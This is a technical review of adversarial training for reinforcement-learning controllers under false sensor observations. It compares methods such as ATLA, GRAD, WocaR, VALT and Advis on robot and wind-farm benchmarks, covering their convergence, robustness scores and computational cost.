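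Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the maximin and minimax values of a finite game are equal if each player can draw a policy at random and follow it for the whole episode. A memoryless random policy instead makes a new draw at every step.

Suppose an episode has three steps and the victim can take action A or B. It sees observation x in the first step and y in the second, and earns 1 if its two actions differ. In the third step the attacker shows either x or y, and the victim earns 1 for choosing A. A memoryless victim must respond to each observation the same way in whichever step it appears.

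If the victim commits first, its best policy is to play A with probability 3/4 on both observations. Its first two actions then differ with probability 3/8, so its guaranteed return is 3/8 + 3/4 = 1.125. If the attacker commits first, its best policy is to show x half the time in the third step. The victim can then play A on x and B on y, for a return of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The two values differ, so this game has no equilibrium in memoryless policies.

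A victim that tosses a coin before the episode can close the gap. On heads it plays A on x and B on y, and on tails the reverse. Its first two actions always differ, and its third is A half the time whatever the attacker shows, so it is guaranteed 1.5 on average. This assumes the attacker reacts only to the current state and cannot infer the coin toss from earlier actions. A victim that can count steps earns 2 every time, which is another reason to give the victim a memory.

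In a related negative result, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that an SA-MDP may have no stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) that is best from every state at once. An ordinary MDP always has one. In the L-and-R game, for example, always answering L guarantees 1 when the true state is L and nothing when it is R, while always answering R does the opposite. A policy that guaranteed 1 in both states would have to give two different answers to the same observation.

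ATLA maximises the average return over starting states, so it does not need a policy that is best in every state. But the result rules out solving the victim's problem state by state, the way the attacker's problem can be solved with the Bellman equation.

### What the training runs show

Zhang and colleagues (2021) write that training "does reliably converge" in all their environments. The remark comes in a discussion of how many steps ATLA needs, and they do not say which quantity settled. They did, however, run the RS attack on the combined victim, with its LSTM and smoothness regularizer, at five points during training:

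| Robot | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 716 | 631 | 1089 | 3181 | 2244 |
| Walker2d | 882 | 1744 | 739 | 2550 | 3239 |
| HalfCheetah | 3986 | 3986 | 4911 | 4571 | 4806 |
| Ant | 216 | 1903 | 3040 | 3040 | 4136 |

The victims generally became more robust, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but only HalfCheetah's score looks settled. Ant's was still rising steeply when training ended. Walker2d's score fell by 1005 points between 40 and 60 per cent of training, and Hopper's fell by 937 in the last fifth. These drops are about eleven and more than seven standard errors respectively, too large to be noise between episodes. The table probably contains copying errors, because two neighbouring entries for HalfCheetah are identical down to their standard deviations, and so are two for Ant, although the natural rewards differ.

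These drops do not prove that the players were cycling. Walker2d's natural reward fell from 3506 to 2203 as its score under RS fell, so the policy may have become worse at walking, which can happen in ordinary PPO. Hopper's last drop looks more like a loss of robustness, since its natural reward fell by only 278. Identifying a cycle would require testing each saved victim against attackers from earlier and later rounds.

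Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, ran this kind of test on a simulated wind farm. The victim steers two turbines to produce as much power as possible, and the attacker adds errors to readings such as wind speed and direction. Both learn by PPO, and both observe the last ten measurements as well as the current one. Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training them:

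- In the arms race, each new victim trains for 250,000 steps against the latest attacker only, and the next attacker then trains against that victim.
- In synthetic self-play, each new victim trains against all earlier attackers, with one drawn at random for each episode.
- In self-play, victim and attacker learn together in a single loop. This is the closest of the three to ATLA.

Only self-play levelled off, with the attacker dominating the victim. The arms race and synthetic self-play had not settled, and Quick and colleagues think it likely that none of the three ever will. In the arms race, the victim from iteration 6 had effectively forgotten how to handle ordinary random noise, and the victim from iteration 9 had effectively forgotten how to operate with correct readings. The attackers also forgot, as later ones from the arms race and synthetic self-play did less harm to a fixed expert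 controller than the first ones had.

The arms race nevertheless produced the most robust victim. Against the strongest attackers from each method, its worst result was still 8 per cent more power than turbines that do not steer, while other victims lost as much as 39 per cent. Quick and colleagues had picked this victim as the best of its series, and each pairing covered only five short episodes. But the result shows that a method can produce a good victim without converging, and that levelling off does not guarantee one.

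If robustness rises and falls during training, it matters which saved policy is kept. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) recommends selecting the one that performs best under attack, not the one with the highest natural reward. On Hopper, the policy from 80 per cent of the way through ATLA training would have scored 937 points more under RS than the final one. The selected policy still needs testing against new attackers, because the best of several scores under one attack tends to overstate the policy's robustness.

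### An off-policy victim against an on-policy attacker

Nakanishi and colleagues tested alternating training with a victim that learns by SAC and an attacker that learns by PPO, a combination they call SAC-PPO. They spread the victim's training evenly between the attacker's updates. On HalfCheetah this works out at about 410 steps of victim data for every attacker batch of 2,048. The attacker was active for only half of the victim's data collection, because constant attacks made the victim too pessimistic to learn well. On Ant the attacker was PA-AD. The worst-attack scores were:

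| Robot | SAC | SAC with smoothness regularizer | SAC-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2026 | 1823 |
| Hopper | 2979 | 2947 | 3198 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5180 | 1343 |
| Ant | −1953 | 68 | −354 |

Alternating training improved on ordinary SAC on all four robots, but on three of them SAC-PPO scored lower than SAC with only the regularizer, which uses no learned attacker.

Two of those three differences are weak evidence. Each score is an average over 20 episodes. The HalfCheetah gap is smaller than its standard error, and the Ant gap is about 1.7 standard errors. The HalfCheetah score of 1823 also comes from a gradient attack on the victim's Q-function. Under the learned attackers alone, the lowest scores were 2052 for SAC-PPO and 2026 for regularized SAC.

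The Walker2d gap is far too large to be noise, but it has more than one possible cause. Without any attack, SAC-PPO earned 3493 and regularized SAC earned 5840, so the victim from alternating training was already worse at walking. It is also unclear whether SAC-PPO used the regularizer on Walker2d, because the results table marks it as regularized only on HalfCheetah and Ant, while the settings list gives a penalty weight for all four robots.

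Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that alternating training has difficulty reaching a sharp saddle point. At a saddle point, the victim's policy maximizes the return and the attacker's policy minimizes it, each given the other. If the saddle point is sharp, a small imbalance between the two learning speeds can push the policies away from it. They offer this as a hypothesis, which the final scores cannot confirm. A direct test would vary that balance and measure how far each policy is from its best response to the other.

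Another possible explanation is that SAC learns from stored data that older policies collected. Nakanishi and colleagues describe the mismatch between that data and the current policy as an unsolved problem in robust off-policy learning. Their PPO results also suggest that alternation in general is not to blame, since ATLA had a higher worst-attack score than regularized PPO with a memory on three of the four robots. The trouble may therefore lie in combining SAC with a PPO attacker. One of the two versions of VALT, their method without a separately trained attacker, outscored SAC-PPO on all four robots, but VALT differs from SAC-PPO in too many ways to isolate the cause.

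### What theory guarantees

The available convergence proofs cover easier problems than ATLA's. Kaiqing Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, analysed RARL on linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. Even there, updating the players in turns can produce a controller that makes the system unstable if the initial controller is not robust enough. They proved that a double-loop version, which brings the attacker close to its best response before each update of the controller, converges to the optimum from a suitable starting point.

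ATLA lacks both safeguards. The victim starts untrained, and the attacker gets one update per round. The proof also assumes that both players observe the true state, as they do in RARL.

Another way to keep the attacker near its best response is to let it learn much faster than the victim. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) proves that policy-gradient players reach a min-max equilibrium in finite zero-sum games if their learning rates are far enough apart. The proof again requires both players to observe the state, and it requires every step to have some chance of ending the game. The memoryless ATLA settings do not follow the learning-rate rule, since the attacker learns faster than the victim on two robots and more slowly on the other two.

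These proofs are hard to extend mainly because the victim does not observe the true state. When a victim does observe it, small steps can improve any policy short of the best response, under mild conditions. A memoryless victim with false observations can get stuck at a suboptimal policy that no small step improves. The hardness result of McMahan and colleagues also implies that no efficient method can solve every finite problem unless P = NP, although it does not show that walking robots are among the hard cases. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) notes that policy-gradient methods for games with hidden information also lack a proof that they converge with high probability when they learn from sampled episodes.

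A small penalty for moving away from even odds can make convergence easier. In the L-and-R game, suppose the penalty pulls each player's probability 5 per cent of the way back to 1/2 at every update. The circles then become inward spirals, and after 27 rounds the swings are a quarter of their original size. In most games the penalty also moves the point where the players settle. The new point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but no player always takes the best one.

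Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. Their attacker starts by choosing partly at random and becomes fully rational as training gradually reduces the randomness. The victim therefore begins with an easier problem and ends with the original one. As in RARL, the attacker acts on the robot directly, so their results do not show that the method works for false observations.

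### GRAD: training against a mixture of opponents

In the cycling game each player forgets the opponent before last. GRAD, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, keeps every opponent. It adapts policy space response oracles, a general algorithm for large games, and maintains one population of victims and another of attackers. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm runs every victim against every attacker and records the average returns in a table.
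2. It treats the table as a small game in which each player picks one row or column, and computes the equilibrium. This gives a probability for each victim and each attacker.
3. It trains a new victim by reinforcement learning against attackers drawn with those probabilities, and adds it to the population.
4. It trains a new attacker against victims drawn in the same way, and adds that too.
5. It fills in the new entries of the table, computes the new equilibrium and returns to step 3. It stops when neither new policy does noticeably better than the current mixture.

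The algorithm takes two rounds on the L-and-R game. It starts with a trusting victim and a truthful attacker, and the first round adds the swapping attacker. At the equilibrium of the small game, the attacker now swaps, so the second round adds the inverting victim. With two policies each, both sides mix them evenly at equilibrium. No new policy can improve on the return of 1/2 for either side, so the algorithm stops.

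Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed maximum length and there are finitely many actions. Until then, each round must add a deterministic policy that is new to the population, and there are only finitely many of these, so the process must end. If each new policy comes within ε/4 of the true best response, and the two new policies together gain less than ε/2 against the current mixtures, then the exploitability of the mixtures is below ε.

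The proof does not establish whether PPO can find responses that good. To do so, the victim must solve a partially observable problem nearly optimally. A robot's torques are also continuous, so the finite count of policies does not apply. Even in a finite problem, the count can be very large. A memoryless victim with 30 possible observations and two actions has more than a billion deterministic policies. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that in some games this family of algorithms takes exponentially long in the worst case, although it often stops much earlier.

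The guarantee applies to the mixture of victims, not to any single victim in it. To benefit, an operator would have to draw a victim from the mixture for each episode and keep the draw secret from the attacker.

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on the four usual robots and on Humanoid, with attackers trained from scratch against each finished victim. They report that it was more robust than earlier methods under both ordinary per-step budgets and attacks correlated over time. For observation attacks with ordinary budgets, they give the scores only in a bar chart, without numbers. They report that GRAD led by 17 per cent on Humanoid when an attacker with an ordinary budget altered the action instead of the observation. When such an attacker could alter both, GRAD came first on all five robots and led by more than 20 per cent on Humanoid.

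We can't attribute these gains to the populations alone, because GRAD also trained for longer. It trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA baselines trained for 2 million and 10 million. On the smaller robots, the baselines also had less than half as many steps as the original ATLA victims. The choice of attacker can't be the whole explanation for the gains, because one baseline, a version of PA-ATLA, used the same time-correlated attacker as GRAD.

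The wind-farm results also suggest that keeping old opponents is not enough. Synthetic self-play kept every earlier attacker, and in nearly all iterations its victims did best with correct readings and with ordinary noise. But after iteration 8 they too forgot how to operate with correct readings, and the arms race produced the more robust victim. Synthetic self-play draws old attackers with equal probability, whereas GRAD uses equilibrium probabilities, which are low for attackers that no longer do harm. No published comparison isolates the effect of this difference.

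### Keeping the task solvable

Self-play on the wind farm levelled off with the attacker in control, and training with a population would not necessarily prevent that. If the attacks are so strong that every action leads to failure, the victim has nothing to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026, proposes limiting the attacker according to how much reward the victim can still achieve, instead of giving it the same budget in every state.

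Let Q₀(s, a) be the best achievable return after taking action a in state s without an attack, and Q_w(s, a) the best achievable return under the strongest allowed attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

Q_w(s, a) + α [Q₀(s, a) − Q_w(s, a)]

for every state and action. If the two returns are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 within reach. At α = 0 the rule permits every attack in the original set, and at α = 1 it permits only attacks that a well-adapted policy can overcome completely.

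α also determines when the victim should give up a risky route for a safer one. If the attacks lower returns roughly to the permitted minimum, the victim should switch when the gain under the strongest attack is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss without an attack. In the earlier example, suppose the narrow bridge is worth 10 in clear weather and 2 in the worst fog, while the wide one is worth 8 and 6. Switching to the wide bridge loses 2 in clear weather and gains 4 in the worst fog. At α = 0.6 the gain must exceed 3, so the victim should take the wide bridge. At α = 0.75 it must exceed 6, so the narrow bridge is still better.

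The optimal returns are unknown in practice, so the training program keeps a slowly updated copy of the victim and learns a critic that predicts this copy's return for each attack strength. In each state it tries 40 strengths and finds the largest one that keeps the predicted return above the limit. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that value, so that the critic also trains on other strengths. A gradient through the victim and its critic determines the direction of the change to the observation. The attack is therefore weaker in states where a mistake would be fatal than in states where the victim can recover.

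The experiments with observation attacks started from a SAC victim already trained on HalfCheetah and continued for 30 million steps, with three runs per setting. Victims trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 were robust across a wide range of attack strengths, and α = 0.6 worked best. Victims trained at a single fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader robustness, but the victim with α = 0.6 did better at every strength tested and had a higher natural reward.

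These tests used gradient-based attacks, like the ones used in training, so the scores do not show how the victims would perform against SA-RL or PA-AD. The tests also limited the overall size of the change rather than the change to each coordinate, which makes the scores hard to compare with ATLA's.

Preserving reward does not stop the players from cycling. If we apply the rule to the total return of the L-and-R game, it allows both deterministic attackers at any α, because a victim adapted to either one earns the full reward of 1. The attacker that swaps half the time limits every victim to 1/2, which is also the worst case, so any α above 0 forbids it. The rule therefore permits the two attackers that keep the cycle going and excludes the equilibrium attacker.

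## What does the adversary cost, and can it be avoided?

Alternating training adds a second learner, which requires more simulation, computing time and settings to tune. Papers that propose alternatives usually say that ATLA doubles the computation needed for training, but this is only a rough guide. On Hopper, ATLA's original settings use five times as many simulation steps as SA-PPO but take less than twice as long.

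### Counting the steps

Zhang and colleagues report 5 million training steps for ATLA on the three smaller robots and 10 million on Ant, while Nakanishi and colleagues report 10 million and 20 million for the same settings. The figures differ because Zhang and colleagues count only the victim's steps, and the attacker collects an equal number. Nakanishi and colleagues count both players' steps, and do the same for SAC-PPO. For SAC-PPO on HalfCheetah, they list 1 million steps for the victim and 2,048 × 2,441 (about 5 million) for the attacker, or about 6 million in total.

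ATLA takes twice as many steps as a method that trains the victim for equally long. In the 2021 tests, however, PPO and SA-PPO victims trained for only 2 million steps on the smaller robots, so ATLA used five times as many steps as they did there and twice as many on Ant. Nakanishi and colleagues trained their PPO victims for 5 million steps on the smaller robots, so their table shows a factor of two throughout.

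### Counting the hours

Environment steps matter most when they are slow or risky, as on a real robot. In MuJoCo they are fast, and much of the training time goes into updating the networks. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, timed five robust training methods on the same type of graphics card. The five include their own method, WocaR, which trains no attacker, and RADIAL (2021), which lowers an upper bound on the training loss under attack.

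| Method | Hopper: steps (millions) | Hopper: hours | Ant: steps (millions) | Ant: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 2 | 3.0 | 10 | 8.9 |
| ATLA | 5 | 5.6 | 10 | 12.8 |
| PA-ATLA | 5 | 5.2 | 10 | 12.3 |
| RADIAL | 4 | 3.2 | 10 | 10.2 |
| WocaR | 2 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The step counts for ATLA match those in the 2021 paper, so they also appear to omit the steps used to train the attacker. The hours presumably include the attacker's training time.

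Andam and colleagues timed their own implementations on HalfCheetah, using ordinary processors and 2 million steps per method. ATLA took 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO, and PPO with the smoothness regularizer took 1.9 times as long. ATLA spent twice as much time collecting data as the regularized method did, as we would expect if the attacker's steps are added to the 2 million. The regularized method had to compute bounds on the network's output, which took longer than the time it saved on simulation. It still finished about 13 per cent sooner than ATLA because the rest of its optimisation took less time.

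PA-ATLA was the slowest method compared, taking 3.9 times as long as PPO. Its data collection took almost four times as long as ATLA's, probably because the PA-AD actor computes a gradient before every simulated step.

Sun and colleagues had found the opposite when they timed the two attackers against fixed victims. On Ant, 5 million steps took 4.88 hours with SA-RL and 3.76 hours with PA-AD. For 2 million steps, the times were 1.92 and 1.46 hours on Walker2d, and 1.76 and 1.40 hours on HalfCheetah. They attribute the time saved to the director's smaller network, but that can't be the whole explanation. The attacker's output shrinks from 111 numbers to 8 on Ant and only from 17 to 6 on HalfCheetah, yet the time saved is almost as large on HalfCheetah (20 per cent) as on Ant (23 per cent). Sun and colleagues used graphics cards and different code, and either difference could have reversed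 the order.

### Tuning the attacker

ATLA adds three settings for the attacker: the learning rates of its policy and its critic, and its entropy bonus. Across the ATLA victims of 2021, good learning rates range from 0.00001 to 0.01 for the attacker's policy and from 0.000003 to 0.03 for its critic. On Hopper, the best rate for the attacker's policy rose from 0.001 to 0.01 when the victim gained an LSTM, then fell to 0.003 when Zhang and colleagues added the smoothness regularizer. Settings that work for one kind of victim are therefore unlikely to suit another.

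The choice of attacker changes how much searching this takes. In the Walker2d search described earlier, only one of 216 SA-RL settings brought the victim's reward below 2000, compared with about a fifth of the PA-AD settings. Someone trying settings in random order would need 108 attempts for an even chance of finding the good SA-RL setting, but about four to find a good PA-AD one. At the training times above, those attempts would take roughly 207 hours for SA-RL and 6 hours for PA-AD.

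Each trial takes more computation in alternating training, because the experimenter has to train a victim and then attack it to find out whether the setting was good. Each setting also needs more than one run. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 victims per method, so at 10 million steps per victim, a single ATLA score on Hopper took 210 million steps.

Testing can take even more computing time than training. Zhang and colleagues used 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers per victim. At 4.88 hours each, these would take 490 to 980 hours on Ant, whereas training the victim takes about 13. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per victim, counting the Q-functions of the RS attack, and report about 8,292 processor-hours per robot for six training methods.

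They used so many attackers because the best settings depend on the victim. They ran PA-AD with 432 settings against six kinds of victim, and the strongest 5 per cent of settings for each kind had little overlap. They also tried a smaller search of at most 56 randomly sampled RS settings, which came close to the strongest attack from the full grid but never beat it. A victim trained without an attacker still needs the same tests.

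### Alternating training on a smaller budget

There would be less reason to replace ATLA if it needed fewer training steps than its designers gave it. Sun and colleagues trained ATLA and PA-ATLA for 2 million steps on the smaller robots and 5 million on Ant. Liang and colleagues also used 2 million steps on the smaller robots, but 7.5 million on Ant. The table compares the worst-attack scores from these runs with those after full training. In the full runs, ATLA means the version with an LSTM and the smoothness regularizer.

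| Robot | ATLA: full | ATLA: Sun, reduced | ATLA: Liang, reduced | PA-ATLA: full | PA-ATLA: Sun, reduced | PA-ATLA: Liang, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1232 | 477 | 1135 | 1529 | 1024 | 1458 |
| Walker2d | 1224 | 516 | 1544 | 2248 | 1072 | 1987 |
| HalfCheetah | 2576 | 856 | 1856 | 3840 | 1670 | 3085 |
| Ant | 220 | −18 | −349 | 2986 | 2403 | 1765 |

PA-ATLA did better than ATLA on every robot in both sets of short runs. Much of its lead comes from results under PA-AD, the attack it trained against. Under the SA-RL attack, the two methods were close on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

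It is much less clear from the scores how many steps alternating training needs. On Hopper, cutting the budget lowered ATLA's score by 61 per cent in one set of runs and by 8 per cent in the other. On Ant, the victims with 7.5 million steps did worse than those with 5 million. On Walker2d, one ATLA victim did better after 2 million steps than the fully trained victim. The two papers have the same four authors, so differences in expertise are unlikely to explain the inconsistent results. The papers may have counted the attacker's steps differently, or the variation between training runs may be as large as the effect of the budget. The short runs suggest that PA-ATLA is the better choice when steps are scarce.

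### WocaR: a critic for the worst attack

WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) replaces the attacker with a second critic that estimates the victim's value under the strongest possible attack. This critic learns from the steps the victim takes anyway.

It relies on the fact that a false observation can harm the victim only through the action it triggers. For a deterministic policy π, the actions that an attacker can induce in state s are

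A_adv(s) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ is in B(s) }.

Liang and colleagues define the worst-attack Bellman operator, which turns any guess Q for the victim's action values into a new one:

(TQ)(s, a) = Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′)].

This is the attacker's Bellman equation from earlier, rewritten in terms of actions. Applying it repeatedly converges in the same way, here to the victim's true action values under the strongest attack.

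Suppose the victim takes a step that earns a reward of 1 and arrives in a state where its own choice is worth 10, but where the attacker can induce an action worth 4. At γ = 0.9, the ordinary target for the first action is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while the worst-attack target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. A third action worth −20 doesn't affect the worst-attack target if no allowed observation would trigger it. If the policy were smooth enough that no allowed observation triggered the action worth 4 either, the target would return to 10.

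The values of 10 and 4 in this example include the effect of later attacks, unlike the Q-functions used in the critic-based and RS attacks. WocaR's critic can therefore assign a low value to a state that is dangerous only if the attack continues.

Finding A_adv, the exact set of actions the attacker can induce, would mean checking every allowed observation. WocaR instead uses convex relaxation, which bounds the network's output layer by layer. For a robot, this gives a lowest and a highest value for each torque. The resulting box contains every action in A_adv but may also contain others, so WocaR's worst-case estimate is a lower bound.

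The box usually contains other actions too. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units that both equal x, and an output equal to their difference, which is always 0. Simple interval bounds are computed for each unit separately, so they allow any output from −2 to 2.

Including impossible actions can only lower the minimum. If the box in the earlier example also contained an action worth 2, the target would fall from 4.6 to 2.8. The solution computed with the box is therefore never above the victim's true worst-case value, so WocaR may make the victim too cautious. ATLA may instead leave the victim overconfident, because the score under a trained attacker is never below that value.

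The guarantee covers the exact solution, not the neural network that approximates it. With continuous actions, WocaR searches the box with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may miss the worst action. The paper is also inconsistent about how the box is computed, using interval bounds in the pseudocode but bounds found by gradient search in the list of settings. A gradient search can miss actions the attacker could induce, and the estimate would then no longer be a lower bound.

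**The three losses.** Write Q_w for the worst-attack critic.

- The estimation loss trains the critic. It is the average squared difference between Q_w(s, a) and the target r + γ min Q_w(s′, a′), with the minimum taken over the box.
- The worst-attack policy loss is −Σₐ π(a | s) Q_w(s, a), averaged over the visited states. Lowering it makes the victim favour actions that remain good under attack.
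- The weighted smoothness loss multiplies the usual smoothness penalty by w(s), the gap between the best and the worst action value in state s. In Pong the weight is high when the ball is close to the victim's bat and low when no action matters much.

The victim minimises its ordinary PPO loss plus weighted versions of the last two losses. The weight on the worst-attack loss starts at zero and rises to 0.8, or 0.5 on Ant. A higher weight makes the victim more robust but lowers its natural reward. Andam and colleagues found that the published code leaves out the state weights w(s), so it is unclear whether these weights contributed to the reported scores.

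Liang and colleagues say that WocaR halves the number of steps and the training time. Their table shows a larger saving on Hopper, where WocaR takes 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, and the ATLA methods take 5 million steps and at least 5.2 hours. If we include the attacker's steps, WocaR needs only a fifth as many. On Ant, WocaR needs 25 per cent fewer steps by their count and about 30 per cent less time, based on the table's figures of 8.7 hours for WocaR and at least 12.3 for the ATLA methods. The text instead gives 4 hours and at least 7. WocaR hardly saves any time over SA-PPO on Ant, because each of its steps takes longer.

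The paper reports better worst-attack scores for WocaR than for fully trained PA-ATLA on all four robots: 2390 against 1529 on Hopper, 2722 against 2248 on Walker2d, 4269 against 3840 on HalfCheetah and 3164 against 2986 on Ant. The lead on Ant is doubtful. The table repeats PA-ATLA's average from the earlier paper but gives its standard deviation as 364 instead of 864. With the original figure, the lead is less than one and a half standard errors. Later reruns gave WocaR much lower scores on some robots.

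On the Atari game BankHeist, WocaR scored 879 and PA-ATLA scored 757 under the PA-AD attack with a budget of 3/255. Both used A2C, so this is a fairly direct comparison between estimating the worst attack and training against a learned one.

### VALT: an attacker taken from the victim's critic

Nakanishi and colleagues' virtual alternative training (VALT) keeps an attacker but derives it from the victim's critic, so the attacker needs no environment steps.

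The method relies on the fact, described earlier, that the attacker's value is the negative of the victim's. If Q(s, a) is the victim's action value under attack, the attacker's value for showing observation ŝ in state s is −V(s, ŝ), where

V(s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a).

(This omits the entropy term that SAC adds to V.) The victim acts on ŝ, but the critic evaluates the action in the true state s. A critic that has already learned Q therefore contains everything an attacker would have to learn.

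VALT's attacker is soft, meaning that it prefers damaging observations without always choosing the worst one. It minimises the victim's expected value plus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its own distribution ν and a reference distribution p. VALT uses the uniform distribution over the allowed observations as p. Setting the derivative to zero shows that log(ν/p) must equal −V/α plus a constant, so

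ν(ŝ | s) = p(ŝ | s) exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose three observations are allowed, and the victim's value after seeing them is 10, 8 and 2:

| α | Value 10 | Value 8 | Value 2 | Victim's average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 94% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 28% | 31% | 41% | 6.1 |

As α approaches zero, the attacker always picks the worst observation. As α grows, its choices approach uniform noise, under which the victim would average 6.7. The soft attacker uses the same idea as the quantal response equilibrium described earlier, and Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that this makes training more stable.

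Two versions implement the formula. VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate the soft attacker, using only stored states and the victim's critic. It resets and retrains this network every 1,000 or 2,000 steps, which may keep the network from getting stuck on one attack. VALT-EPS has no attacker network. It takes two gradient steps to find a bad observation, shows the victim that observation with probability κ, and otherwise shows one drawn uniformly at random. κ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the victim first learns under random noise.

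### Why old data become usable

An ATLA attacker cannot reuse its records (s, Δ, −r, s′) after the victim changes, because the updated victim may respond to the same Δ with a different action.

VALT's critic learns from records of the form (s, a, r, s′), where s and s′ are true states and a is the action the victim took. Each record describes how the robot responds to a set of torques, which doesn't depend on what observation led to the action or which policy chose it. Only the value of the next state depends on the current victim and attacker, and the algorithm recomputes that value each time it uses the record. VALT can therefore use SAC, which learns from up to a million stored steps, though the mismatch between old data and the current policy, mentioned earlier, remains.

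WocaR's critic could use stored data for the same reason, so Nakanishi and colleagues also tried combining WocaR with SAC. The victims learned well at first but collapsed on all four robots as the budget grew. The critic takes attacks into account, but the policy still trains only on true observations. Nakanishi and colleagues think the victim therefore never learns to act on false observations, and the critic's estimates keep falling. VALT-EPS failed similarly on Ant when they left the attacker out of the policy update. At least with SAC, the victim seems to need an attacker during training, though the attacker need not run in the environment.

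### What VALT achieves with fewer steps

The table gives the worst-attack scores. The last column shows the better of ATLA and PA-ATLA in the same tests, after 10 million steps on the smaller robots and 20 million on Ant.

| Robot | VALT steps | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | Regularized SAC | ATLA or PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.5 million | 3212 | 2986 | 2947 | 1806 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 4647 | 3584 | 2026 | 3504 |
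| Walker2d | 1.5 million | 3442 | 4981 | 5180 | 2359 |
| Ant | 3 million | 1487 | 2757 | 68 | 2700 |

VALT used 7 to 20 times fewer steps than alternating training with PPO. Most of that saving comes from SAC, since undefended SAC victims trained for equally few steps. VALT's contribution is to keep the saving during robust training, whereas SAC-PPO lost it because its PPO attacker added 5 million steps, or 10 million on Ant. The saving in hours is likely to be smaller, because SAC updates its networks after every step.

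SAC also explains much of the robustness on Hopper and Walker2d. An undefended SAC victim scored 2979 on Hopper, almost the same as VALT-SOFT. On Walker2d, SAC with only the smoothness regularizer scored slightly higher than either version of VALT. The evidence for VALT comes from HalfCheetah and Ant, where both versions did much better than regularized SAC.

Even on Ant, VALT-SOFT, the better version, had a lowest score of only 2757, while a regularized PPO victim with a memory scored 3196 after 10 million steps. The gap is about one and a half standard errors, and the attacks differed: VALT-SOFT's lowest score came from a gradient attack on its own Q-function, whereas the PPO victim faced the weaker attack on V. Under the learned SA-RL and PA-AD attackers, VALT-SOFT never averaged less than 3684. Its natural reward was also higher, at 6719 compared with 5543 for the PPO victim. The PPO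 victim may be as robust or slightly more so, but it needed over three times as many steps.

### Adversarial importance sampling

Adversarial importance sampling (Advis), which Andam and colleagues proposed in 2026, needs neither an attacker nor a second critic. It uses the victim's attack-free episodes to estimate what the average return would have been under attack.

Importance sampling is a general way to evaluate one policy with data from another. If the new policy would have been twice as likely to produce a certain episode, that episode counts double in the average. Advis gives each episode the weight

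ρ = ∏ₜ π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where π_old is the policy that collected the data and π_wc is an approximation of the victim under the worst attack. To construct π_wc, Advis computes a box of possible actions by convex relaxation, as WocaR does. If an action turned out better than the critic had predicted, Advis gives it the lowest probability the box permits. If the action turned out worse, it gets the highest.

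Suppose a victim completes two episodes of two steps each, with returns of 10 and 2. It chose each action with probability 0.5. Under the worst attack, that probability falls to 0.4 for the actions in the first episode and rises to 0.6 for those in the second. The episodes' weights are (0.4/0.5)² = 0.64 and (0.6/0.5)² = 1.44. The estimated return is (0.64 × 10 + 1.44 × 2)/2 = 4.64, compared with an average of 6 without an attack.

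The weights become unmanageable in longer episodes. After 100 such steps, the good episode's weight would be about two ten-billionths and the bad one's over 80 million. Advis therefore works with short stretches of each episode and limits extreme weights. It also raises the budget gradually, so π_wc stays close to π_old early in training. In most of Andam and colleagues' tests, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes made the victims more robust.

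Training then raises the estimated return under attack, or narrows the gap between that estimate and the ordinary return. Andam and colleagues tried three loss functions, and none was best on every robot.

Andam and colleagues describe their estimators as unbiased or consistent, but that would hold only if π_wc were the victim's true policy under attack. Advis chooses the worst case separately for each action, based on that action's observed outcome. The resulting probabilities need not add up to 1, and there may be no single false observation that produces them all. The data also come from episodes without an attack, so they contain little about states that the victim reaches only under attack, which ATLA's victims visit regularly.

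Advis nevertheless had the highest worst-attack score on all three robots in the main comparison. Every method trained for 2 million steps, without a memory or an added smoothness penalty:

| Robot | Advis | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1569 | 869 | 615 |
| Walker2d | 2155 | 222 | 1624 |
| HalfCheetah | 4111 | 343 | 1934 |

The equal budget disadvantages the alternating methods, because their designers trained them for longer and added a memory and a smoothness penalty. Advis also had a lower natural reward than ATLA on every robot (for example, 4627 against 6132 on Walker2d). On HalfCheetah, RADIAL came within 83 points of Advis under the worst attack.

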